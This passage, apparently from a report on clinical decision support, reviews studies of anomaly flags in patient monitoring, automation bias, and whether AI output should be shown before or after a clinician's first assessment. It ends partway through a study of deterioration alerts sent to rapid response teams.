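The best method depends on the vital sign. In one study reviewed in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019), adding the slope raised the AUC for heart rate from 0.63 to 0.66, while for breathing rate the most useful addition was the highest earlier value. The reviewers found only two eligible studies among 7,366 references and rated the evidence as low certainty. More recently, Riccalton and colleagues found three studies that added trends to NEWS2, and prediction improved in all three. One of the models also used how often staff had taken readings, which may partly reflect how worried they already were.

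Trends therefore seem to improve prediction a little. These studies did not measure how often a flag about a trend would alert a doctor to something she had missed.

### Similar patients

Half of all blood results in intensive care fall outside the population range, so comparing patients with healthy people does little to help pick out one odd finding. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore compared each septic patient with other septic patients. They took the records of 30,398 intensive-care patients with suspected sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a large research database from a US hospital, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. Each step contained the patient's demographics, earlier diagnoses, vital signs, latest laboratory results and treatments.

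They used half of these patients to train an encoder, a neural network that turns each step into a list of numbers. During training, they corrupted the records and had the network reconstruct the originals. To do this, the network has to learn which measurements tend to go together, so patients in similar states should get similar lists. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 patients with the closest lists, called the nearest neighbours. It then compares the actual measurements and picks the features on which the new patient differs most from these neighbours.

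The z formula could measure that difference using the neighbours' average and SD instead of the ward's. For a yes-or-no feature such as a history of valve disease, the software could use the share of neighbours who have it. If only five of Deborah Walker's 100 neighbours had valve disease on record, hers would stand out.

This method doesn't flag low blood pressure in a patient whose neighbours all have it too. But if the encoder gives heart rate a lot of weight, a patient with a slow heart rate will get neighbours with slow heart rates, so the method can fail to flag hers when it should. Clinicians can't easily check for this because the encoder's lists of numbers have no plain meaning.

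The nearest neighbours may also not closely resemble the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose study patients whom the encoder placed far from the others. The 100 closest matches for such a patient may differ from them in many ways, and the largest difference may not be the one that matters for treatment.

### A value that does not fit the others

Mr Lowe, another invented patient, has sepsis, a temperature of 39.4°C and a mean arterial pressure of 55. His heart rate is 76. NEWS2 gives that 0 points, and it is less than one SD below the ward average. But fever and low blood pressure normally make the heart beat faster. Suppose past patients with his temperature and blood pressure had heart rates averaging 118, with an SD of 14. Then:

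z = (heart rate − rate expected from his other values) / SD around that expectation = (76 − 118) / 14 = −3.0

His normal heart rate is the anomaly. It is normal because he takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and limits how far it can speed up.

If the software also takes his drugs into account, it might predict a heart rate of 84 with an SD of 12. His z is then −0.7 and the flag disappears. This is an improvement if the doctor already knows about the beta-blocker, because the flag would only have wasted her time. If she doesn't know, she may take the normal pulse as a sign that Mr Lowe is not very ill, and the flag could have prevented that mistake. A designer could keep the flag and include the explanation: "Heart rate 76 despite fever and low blood pressure; takes a beta-blocker."

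Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, applied the same reasoning to what clinicians do. From past records, their software learned how likely clinicians were to order a given drug or test for a patient in a given state. It then scored each actual decision:

anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient's state)

If clinicians gave potassium to 95% of similar patients and this patient got none, the omission would score 0.95. The software scored the same decision again a day later using the newer data and kept the lower score, so an alert appeared only if the decision still looked unusual.

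The researchers trained the software on 2,878 heart-surgery patients and tested it on another 1,608. Fifteen physicians then judged 222 of the alerts, with three reviewing each one. At least two of the three found the alert useful in 55% of cases. This share was 66% for missing laboratory tests, 49% for drugs that clinicians had continued unexpectedly and 40% for missing drugs. It also rose with the alert score, from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. One useful alert concerned a patient whose thyroid hormone order had run out after a week because nobody renewed it when the hospital stay was extended.

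The overall 55% depends on which alerts the researchers chose, and they favoured alerts with high scores. The physicians often disagreed with one another. Because they reviewed old records, the study could not show whether an alert would have changed a patient's care.

Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues also controlled the number of alerts in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a study of 24,658 intensive-care admissions. They limited alerts about each action to a fixed fraction of how often clinicians take it. With a fraction of 0.05, if doctors order aspirin on 40% of patient-days, the software can raise an aspirin alert on at most 2%. At that setting, physicians judged 52% of the alerts correct. The researchers estimated that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 a day in a 20-bed unit.

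*Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a systematic review, describes software by Segal and colleagues that looked for medication errors among statistical outliers. It raised few alerts, and clinicians changed later orders in response.

### How false flags multiply

Each additional feature the software checks raises the chance of a false flag. If it checks 20 independent features, and each has a 1% chance of triggering a flag in a normal patient, 18% of normal patients will get at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 56 features, the number of indicators on the screen in the think-aloud study, 43% would. If the software instead flagged values outside population ranges that each leave out 5% of healthy people, 20 independent features would produce at least one false flag in 64% of them. Repeating the checks every four hours raises these figures further.

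Real features are correlated. A patient with a high systolic pressure, for example, usually has a high mean pressure too. This concentrates the false flags in fewer patients but doesn't change the average. With 20 features that each flag 1% of normal patients, there is still an average of one false flag for every five normal patients.

A stricter threshold reduces false flags, but the software then misses more real changes. If readings follow a bell curve, flagging any z beyond 2.6 in either direction flags 1% of normal readings. Raising the threshold to about 3.0 would cut the share of normal patients with a false flag from 18% to 5%. If illness shifts a patient's usual value by 3 SDs, the software would catch the change about two-thirds of the time with a threshold of 2.6 and about half the time with 3.0.

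The software could also flag a patient only if a reading stays abnormal, as Hauskrecht and colleagues did. If errors were independent, requiring two abnormal readings in a row would cut a 1% false-flag rate to 0.01%. *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds*, a study of continuous monitoring, notes that doctors, too, consider how long an abnormality lasts as well as how severe it is. But if nurses take readings every six hours, waiting for a second one can delay the flag by six hours.

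Always showing the three most unusual features would be a mistake, because every patient has three, however healthy.

### Common causes of false flags

Many false alarms come from incorrect data. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a hospital whose software raised 7,523 alerts in about a year. Recording errors caused about two-thirds of the false alarms, and most of these errors were readings that staff had entered wrongly. Requiring a second reading helps, and so does asking a nurse to repeat the measurement before the software notifies a doctor.

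Missing data can make good care look like a mistake. Hauskrecht and colleagues describe a case in which the software recommended continuing heparin, which prevents clots, two days after heart surgery. The patient was back in surgery because of persistent bleeding, but only the written notes mentioned this, and the software could not read them. Missing readings can also distort trends. If the software fills gaps by repeating the last reading, a rising pulse looks flat until someone measures it again. In *Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward*, nurses found trends with missing or invalid readings hard to interpret, so a flag about a trend should show the actual readings and leave the gaps visible.

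Outdated history caused the flag about Deborah's heart valve. If such a flag showed the dates of the diagnosis and any later test of the same organ, clinicians could more easily see that the history might be out of date.

Some patients have readings that are rare but accurate and harmless, such as a runner's heart rate of 48, so neither a stricter threshold nor a second reading will remove the flag. Comparing the rate with the runner's own baseline will, if one exists. Otherwise a clinician could mark the rate as normal for this patient, ideally with a limit, so that the software still raises a flag if the rate falls to 35. But a personal baseline can also hide a long-standing illness. If untreated thyroid disease has kept a patient's pulse at 110 for months, the software will treat that pulse as normal for her.

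### When the patient is unusual for the model

A patient can also be unlike the model's training records, which makes the model's output less reliable. Such a patient may be clinically ordinary. For example, a model trained on adults may misread a healthy child's X-ray. A patient in severe septic shock is clinically unusual but resembles many of the records used to train an intensive care model.

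*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) studied how physicians react to warnings about an AI model. Four radiologists and four other physicians examined chest X-rays for pneumonia using a mock-up of an AI assistant, which sometimes showed one of four alerts.

| Alert | What it reported | How physicians reacted |
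|---|---|---|
| High confidence | The model was unusually sure | Seven of eight wanted it; some used it to reconsider when they disagreed |
| Low confidence | The model was close to guessing | All four non-radiologists wanted it; radiologists were divided |
| Anomalous input | The X-ray differed from the training data, as a child's would | All four non-radiologists and one radiologist wanted it |
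| Anomalous explanation | The model's answer relied on an area outside the lungs | Least popular; several found the wording confusing |

Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists liked the warnings more than radiologists did because they rely more on the AI. Radiologists could rely on their own reading of the image, and one called the anomalous-input alert "more of a nuisance than anything." The high-confidence alert came closest to prompting a re-assessment. Two physicians said that if they disagreed with it, they would seek another opinion or more information about the patient, though two worried that it would bias them towards the AI's answer.

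The researchers then tested the two confidence alerts with 33 radiologists, who each judged nine X-rays with the alerts and nine without. The alerts did not measurably improve accuracy. There was little room for improvement, because the radiologists got an average of seven of the eight X-rays with unusually high or low confidence right before they saw the AI's answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether such alerts help with hard cases, and it did not test the other two alerts.

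Clinicians can misread a flag if its wording is vague. One physician thought the anomalous-explanation alert meant "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion," when it meant that the AI was probably relying on the wrong information. Clinicians could make the same mistake with a message that just says "unusual case." A more specific message would make clear whether it describes the patient ("Heart rate lower than expected for this fever") or the limits of the software ("Few past patients resemble this one").

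Nearest-neighbour software could detect the second situation by checking how far the 100 neighbours are from the patient. If they are much further away than usual, little evidence supports the claim that a feature is unusual "for patients like her". The measurement may still be correct, so the software could still show Heather Thompson's heart rate of 56 and leave out the comparison.

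## Showing the flag before or after the clinician's first assessment

A flag can reach the clinician before her first assessment (AI first), during it (both together) or after it (clinician first). Most experiments on this order used AI that names a disease or marks a finding on an image, and each compared only two of the three orders.

Showing the AI's answer before the X-ray and showing the two together are hard to tell apart in practice, because when both are on one screen, the reader chooses which to look at first. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues interviewed six ophthalmologists for *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), at a Danish hospital whose software puts coloured labels on images of the retina. Four mostly ignored the labels or looked at them only after going through the images themselves. The other two relied on the labels from the start.

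### The case against AI first

Sánchez says the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from a mammography study. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

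Those numbers probably overstate the danger. The products that hospitals use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and a careless rating in the experiment harmed nobody. Part of each gap also comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Every radiologist had the suggestion while reading, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have followed it less after rating the mammogram themselves.

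Experience may protect readers from AI errors more than Dratsch and colleagues found. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

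Training doesn't seem to be enough to keep physicians from being misled by AI errors. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they liked. One group got the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

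In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So holding back a flag doesn't guarantee that Dr Reyes will form an independent view of Mrs Hall. If the night team told Dr Reyes at handover that the patient was "just sore", she had an anchor before any software was involved.

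Clinicians who see the AI's output first also see where it has found nothing. Sánchez describes a study that tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening. But Bach and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a working clinic. The ophthalmologists spent less time on images the software had labelled green, although they knew it checked for only a few signs of one disease.

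### What happened when radiologists committed first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 findings were present in each X-ray. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after giving their own answers, which they could then change.

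The group that saw the AI's output from the start matched it on 91% of findings in their final answers, compared with 89% for the group that committed to their own answers first. The gap looks small because most findings were absent from most dogs, and nearly everyone agreed about the absent ones. When the AI had marked a finding with a triangle, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

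The 60% threshold allows a cleaner comparison, because a finding at 59% confidence should be about as easy to see on the X-ray as one at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Those who committed to an assessment before seeing the AI reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Some of the jump would probably occur without any triangle, because findings just above the threshold are slightly clearer. The 13-point difference between the two groups' jumps is therefore a better measure of how much the triangle influenced radiologists who saw it early.

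That pull almost disappeared for critical findings, which need immediate care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, 67% of answers in the early group and 65% in the committed group reported it. For flagged findings that were not critical, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully when more was at stake. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

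Committing to an assessment before seeing the AI's made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed findings on which experts seldom disagree. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start were correct 96% of the time, and those who committed first were correct 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90%, but the experiment was too small to determine whether that difference is real.

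The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They also seemed less inclined to consult a colleague. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's findings from the start. These rates have wide margins of error, but they suggest a drawback to answering first. Disagreement with the software is often a good reason to ask a colleague, but people who have already answered may assume the software is wrong.

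### When following the AI more often pays

On a yes-or-no question, a clinician who disagrees with the AI is right exactly when the AI is wrong. Suppose that showing the AI's answer early brings clinicians round to it in an extra share *e* of disagreements, whether or not it is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of disagreements, then:

net gain in correct answers per disagreement = e × p − e × (1 − p) = e × (2p − 1)

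So early display helps if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. Suppose the AI and the radiologist disagree on 100 of 1,000 findings, and the AI is right on 70 of them and the radiologist on 30, so *p* is 0.7. If early display makes the radiologist switch to the AI's answer in ten of those 100, it corrects seven errors and introduces three. The net gain is four correct answers in 1,000, which would be very hard to detect with 19 radiologists. One would expect roughly this result in an experiment like Fogliato and colleagues', where the AI was somewhat better than the people using it.

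Missed problems and false alarms rarely do equal harm. If missing a leak from the bowel is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, following the flag does less harm on average than ignoring it once the flag is right in more than 1 in 21 disagreements, or about 5%. A designer therefore needs to know how often the software is right when the clinician disagrees with it, not just its overall accuracy.

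### When the AI anchors on the clinician

When the clinician assesses the patient first, their assessment can also bias the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) asked 70 US physicians to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour using a customised version of GPT-4. One group pasted each case into the AI and read its diagnoses before giving their own. The other group wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, pasted these in with the case, and then kept or revised their answers.

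| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI's output | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians did better with AI in either order than without it. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the part that matters most for patients, the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. The clinician-first group improved this part of their score in 36% of cases and made it worse in 8%.

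This is evidence in favour of showing the AI's opinion first, but the second opinion given to the clinician-first group was often not independent. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case on its own before considering what the physician had written. They later compared 58 of its analyses, half from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's answers, but it included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time when it had not. Its proposed next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The clinician-first group therefore often got a second opinion that partly repeated their own. In a tenth of their cases, the AI also failed to display its comparison of the two views. An independent AI might have helped them more.

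In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 difficult published cases. They gave each model a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with the reasoning of a simulated clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis.

Good reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis. Much of this gain may be copying, because the expert's own list contained the answer. Misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to list it on average, but the effect varied widely. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop at its highest reasoning setting. The misleading notes also included next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians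 had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

All these models now have successors, and some versions that reasoned for longer were much harder to mislead. Telling a model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on. A hospital could test for this weakness and choose a model accordingly, but a simpler precaution for a re-assessment flag is to compute it without the clinician's provisional diagnosis.

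The rule matters for ordinary statistics as well as for language models. Suppose patients like Mrs Hall have pulses averaging 78 two days after surgery, with an SD of 9. Her pulse of 98 then has a z of (98 − 78) / 9 = 2.2. If the software also uses Dr Reyes's diagnosis of pain, it compares her with patients in pain, whose pulses average, say, 92 with an SD of 12. Her z falls to 0.5 and the flag disappears. Accounting for Mr Lowe's beta-blocker had a similar effect, but he was known to be taking the drug. Pain is only a possible explanation for Mrs Hall's pulse, and the flag should prompt Dr Reyes to check it.

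Leaving out the diagnosis field won't be enough if the software still reads the clinician's note, which begins with "Sore". Even an order for pain relief reveals what she thinks. Some of this information has to stay in, because a drug can change the measurement, and her examination findings are as much facts as a blood result is. A designer therefore has to go through the inputs and separate what the clinician observed or did from what she concluded. The software can use her conclusion after it has computed the flag, as live systems that check a recorded decision do.

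### Physicians who committed first and then converged on the AI

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, report what looks like the opposite of Fogliato and colleagues' result. They tested PULSE, an AI that combines a language model with a search of the medical literature, on 82 difficult endocrinology cases, many involving very rare diseases. PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases. Junior specialists working alone did so in 35%, and residents in 23%.

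Five junior specialists diagnosed every case themselves, then read PULSE's output and diagnosed the case again. A separate group of three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output alongside the case from the start. Final accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in the first group and 45% to 62% in the second. But the first group's final answers were closer to PULSE's, with a physician-AI correlation of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the second group.

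The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Fogliato and colleagues counted how often a radiologist gave the same answer as the AI. The PULSE correlation appears to measure whether the physician and the AI got the same cases right, because it closely tracks the share of cases that only one of them solved. If so, a physician and an AI that gave different wrong diagnoses would count as agreeing. The five physicians who committed to an answer first solved almost the same cases as PULSE, which suggests that they adopted its correct answers but is weaker evidence about whether they adopted its mistakes.

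The tasks also gave clinicians different reasons to change their minds. A veterinary radiologist who ticked "absent" had looked for the finding and not seen it, and a red triangle showed her only that the AI disagreed. A junior endocrinologist facing a disease she had never seen may have had little confidence in her first answer, and PULSE could offer a diagnosis she hadn't considered, along with the literature on it. PULSE was also right far more often than junior endocrinologists were. Physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after reading its output.

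| | Fogliato and colleagues | Everett and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 veterinary radiologists | 70 physicians | 8 junior specialists, 3 residents |
| How they came to each order | Researchers balanced the groups for experience | At random, by session | Separate groups, with residents in only one |
| Task | Report 33 findings as present or absent | Give diagnoses and next steps | Name the disease |
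| AI alone | Somewhat better than the radiologists | Better than unaided physicians | Far better than unaided juniors |
| Who ended up closer to the AI | Those who saw it from the start | Not compared | Those who committed first |
| Accuracy | No clear difference | AI first better on final diagnosis and next steps | Similar |

The PULSE groups had only five and six people, so a few individuals could have produced much of the result. The residents varied most and were all in the group that had the AI alongside, so that group's spread of correlations partly reflects who was in it. Chance matters less in Everett and colleagues' trial, but the AI there was not independent. Fogliato and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of order, which seems to show that people who commit to an answer first resist the AI more, at least when they feel competent to judge. The endocrinologists' results suggest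 that this resistance weakens when people don't feel competent.

### Why a second look can fail

A flag shown after the clinician's first assessment can help only if she is willing to change her mind, and telling her to think again doesn't remove the reasons she might not be. Fogliato and colleagues discuss several of these reasons. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and people look for evidence that supports what they already think. The paper also cites research by Kirkebøen and colleagues showing that people who reverse a decision regret it more afterwards, even when the reversal improves the result.

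Reconsidering a diagnosis without new information has a mixed record. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), students had to come up with alternatives to their first diagnosis but kept it in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro and colleagues let 47 residents go back over 16 cases and decide which to revise. They concluded that taking a second look "is not enough".

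Mamede, Hautz and Berendonk (2020), in *Think twice*, found a more encouraging result among internal medicine physicians in Switzerland, who became significantly more accurate when they returned to a case and reflected on it, whichever method of reflection they used. Trained physicians may gain more from a second look than students because they know more diseases that could explain the same facts. But someone who reviews the same facts with the same knowledge will often reach the same answer, and a good flag helps by pointing out a fact the clinician has missed.

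Physicians can change their minds when given a reason. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions, saw or asked for advice from GPT-4 after each, and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man playing the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Before the advice, only 12% chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, the correct answer to one of the questions.

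The physicians in Goh and colleagues' experiment had to interpret an image of a heart tracing, which showed a subtle abnormality. GPT-4 couldn't read the image, so the researchers described the abnormality to it in words. Some physicians had missed the abnormality, and GPT-4's advice may have worked partly by pointing it out. Goh and colleagues doubt this, because the patient's risk score would have fallen in the same category with or without it. If they are wrong, the experiment comes closer than most to testing a flag that points out an unusual feature after a first assessment. But it used one patient and had no group that saw the advice before making an assessment.

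Clinicians may change an answer because they trust the AI, without looking at the case again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed a mammogram reading after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had missed, and about as many had trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

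### Making people decide first

A hospital that wants an independent first assessment could make clinicians record one before they see the flag. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two gentler measures on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

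When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three groups that had an extra step. Those three groups still did worse than people who had no AI, finding the right ingredient only 27% of the time compared with 49%. Across all the questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the extra steps made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without.

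The three measures did not differ significantly from one another. Software that can't detect when a doctor has made up her mind might therefore get some of the benefit by delaying the flag briefly or showing it when she presses a button. Neither guarantees that she has formed a view before seeing the flag, and results from laypeople replacing a potato may not hold for doctors on a ward. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought were more likely to get the whole answer right with the measures in place, but for people who don't, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them resist bad advice, so satisfaction surveys could lead a hospital to choose a less effective design.

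Clinicians have their own objections. Bach and colleagues built a version of the ophthalmologists' software that hid its labels until the doctor had recorded a diagnosis. A doctor who found an abnormality had to explain it in writing before seeing the AI's answer. If only the AI found an abnormality, the software showed the doctor what the AI had found. The researchers took six ophthalmologists through these steps and asked what they thought.

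The main worry about hiding the AI's labels was time. One clinician said it would be "the optimal way to do it" if time were no object. She could skip quickly through images the AI had labelled healthy, but without the labels she would "have to analyse every image as new". Hiding the labels is meant to make clinicians do this, but most of the images are healthy and the number of patients keeps growing. The written explanation was even less popular. One ophthalmologist said it just repeated what he already put in the patient's record.

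Four of the six doctors thought the most useful step was being shown a finding they had missed. This step interrupts doctors only when their assessment differs from the software's, and one said that people get tired and overlook things after hours of screening. But five also felt that the software was now checking their work, whereas before they had checked its output. Some liked this, but another compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive, because he had seen the AI mistake harmless pigment for disease. If clinicians regard a flag as a correction, it should be right, or at least easy to verify.

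Whether committing first takes longer seems to depend on what the clinician would otherwise skip. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray in both orders, but they had to answer all 33 questions whatever the AI said. Their individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a modest delay. In Everett and colleagues' trial, committing first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. Without the six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and probably not due to chance. The AI saved Bach and colleagues' ophthalmologists time because they could look less carefully at some images, and they would lose that saving if they had to commit first.

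### What carries over to flags of unusual features

Nearly all this evidence concerns software that gives an answer. None of these researchers showed the same anomaly flag to some clinicians before their first assessment and to others afterwards. The intensive-care fellows preferred to look first, but some of these experiments suggest that preferences are a poor guide.

The strongest argument against showing AI output before the clinician's first assessment applies less when the output is a plain fact. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study could copy a wrong rating, but "Heart rate up from 66 to 98 over 22 hours" gives Dr Reyes no conclusion to copy, and she can check it against the chart in seconds. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference in how easily doctors can check the output explains why AI has helped with tasks such as finding polyps, where it marks a spot the doctor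 can inspect, but has not reliably helped with open-ended diagnosis, where checking the AI's conclusion takes as much thought as reaching one. If he is right, the case for hiding a flag until after the first assessment would also weaken as the flag gets more factual.

A correct flag can still draw Dr Reyes's attention to the heart and away from the abdomen, and she has no error in the flag to catch. The closest parallel is Fogliato and colleagues' red triangles, each of which drew attention to one finding among 33. The triangles had a modest effect on radiologists, and hardly any on critical findings. But each triangle also showed the AI's opinion of that finding, so the experiment can't separate the effect of drawing attention from the effect of giving an opinion.

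A clinician shown a plain fact will probably find it as hard to change her mind as people did in these experiments. It may be even harder, because the fact doesn't offer an alternative to the explanation she already has. This favours showing the flag soon after she has formed a view, before she has told the patient, written the note and arranged transport. This timing is a guess, because none of the experiments compared a private first impression with a decision that other people had already acted on.

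The effect of an absent flag carries over most directly, because it doesn't depend on the flag's content. If Dr Reyes sees flags beside three names on her list at eight o'clock, she also sees that the other patients have none. The eye-tracking and green-label findings suggest that she will look at those patients less carefully. Holding back only some flags wouldn't solve this problem, because she would take a blank space to mean the software had found nothing. The list would have to hide each patient's routine flags until she had seen that patient.

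## Deterioration alerts that cannot wait for a first assessment

Hiding a flag until the doctor has seen the patient makes sense only if a doctor is about to see the patient. Dr Reyes is on her way to Mrs Hall's bed at eight in the morning, but at two in the morning she is at home, one doctor is covering several wards, and the next readings may be hours away. Nobody on duty has a view of Mrs Hall that an early flag could distort. A deterioration alert, which warns that a patient is likely to become critically ill soon, is meant to get someone to assess her, so the designer mainly has to choose who receives it and what that person must do.

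### When waiting is the wrong rule

Holding an alert back is a mistake when nobody is due to see the patient soon, the illness can get much worse within hours, and an unnecessary visit costs little compared with a missed case. A rough calculation combines these conditions:

expected harm of waiting = q × h × T

Here q is the chance that the patient has the problem and nobody has recognised it, h is the harm per hour of delay, and T is the number of hours until someone would assess the patient anyway. The alert should go out at once if the expected harm of waiting outweighs the burden of an extra visit.

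HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* reports an estimate of h for sepsis, from a study of how quickly patients with suspected sepsis received antibiotics. Mortality was 0.5 percentage points higher for each hour of delay among patients who scored 7 or more on a version of NEWS2, and 1.5 points higher among patients in shock. The researchers found no link between delay and death in patients who scored below 7. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients fastest, which may hide some of the harm from delay.

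Suppose an alert covers patients who score 7 or more, 5% of its alerts concern a patient with unrecognised sepsis, and each hour of delay adds 0.5 percentage points to that patient's risk of death. If a doctor would otherwise arrive in seven and a half hours, waiting adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 7.5 = 0.19 percentage points to mortality across all alerts, or about one death per 530 alerts. At 20 minutes a visit, staff would spend just under 180 hours to prevent that death. If a doctor is due in half an hour, preventing one death takes 8,000 alerts and about 2,700 hours.

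So an alert that is well worth sending at night can be hardly worth sending just before the morning round. Since hospitals know when their rounds are, software could hold a flag for the doctor's first assessment but give it a deadline, after which it goes to whoever is on duty. The patient's condition matters too. Mrs Hall's pulse of 92 at one in the morning gave her a total score of 1, far below the range in which delay measurably mattered, so that flag could reasonably wait until morning.

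### An alert that calls the rapid response team

Nahass and colleagues (2026), in *NEJM AI*, studied an alert that was sent without waiting for a first assessment. It went to rapid response teams, groups of critical-care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards, at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey.

The alert described in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 built into Epic's widely used medical record software. Every 15 minutes, the software recalculated each patient's score from 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. If the score was 60 or higher (the red band), it sent a message to the rapid response team's phones. It sent no message if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or if there had been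 a rapid response or sepsis alert within the previous six hours.

The message also gave the main reason for the alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The health system had considered sending the alert to the patient's own doctor or nurse, but chose the response team to limit administrative work and avoid delays.

The study compared 23,132 high-risk patients, those whose scores reached the red band, before and after the hospitals introduced the system. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the share of their hospital stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

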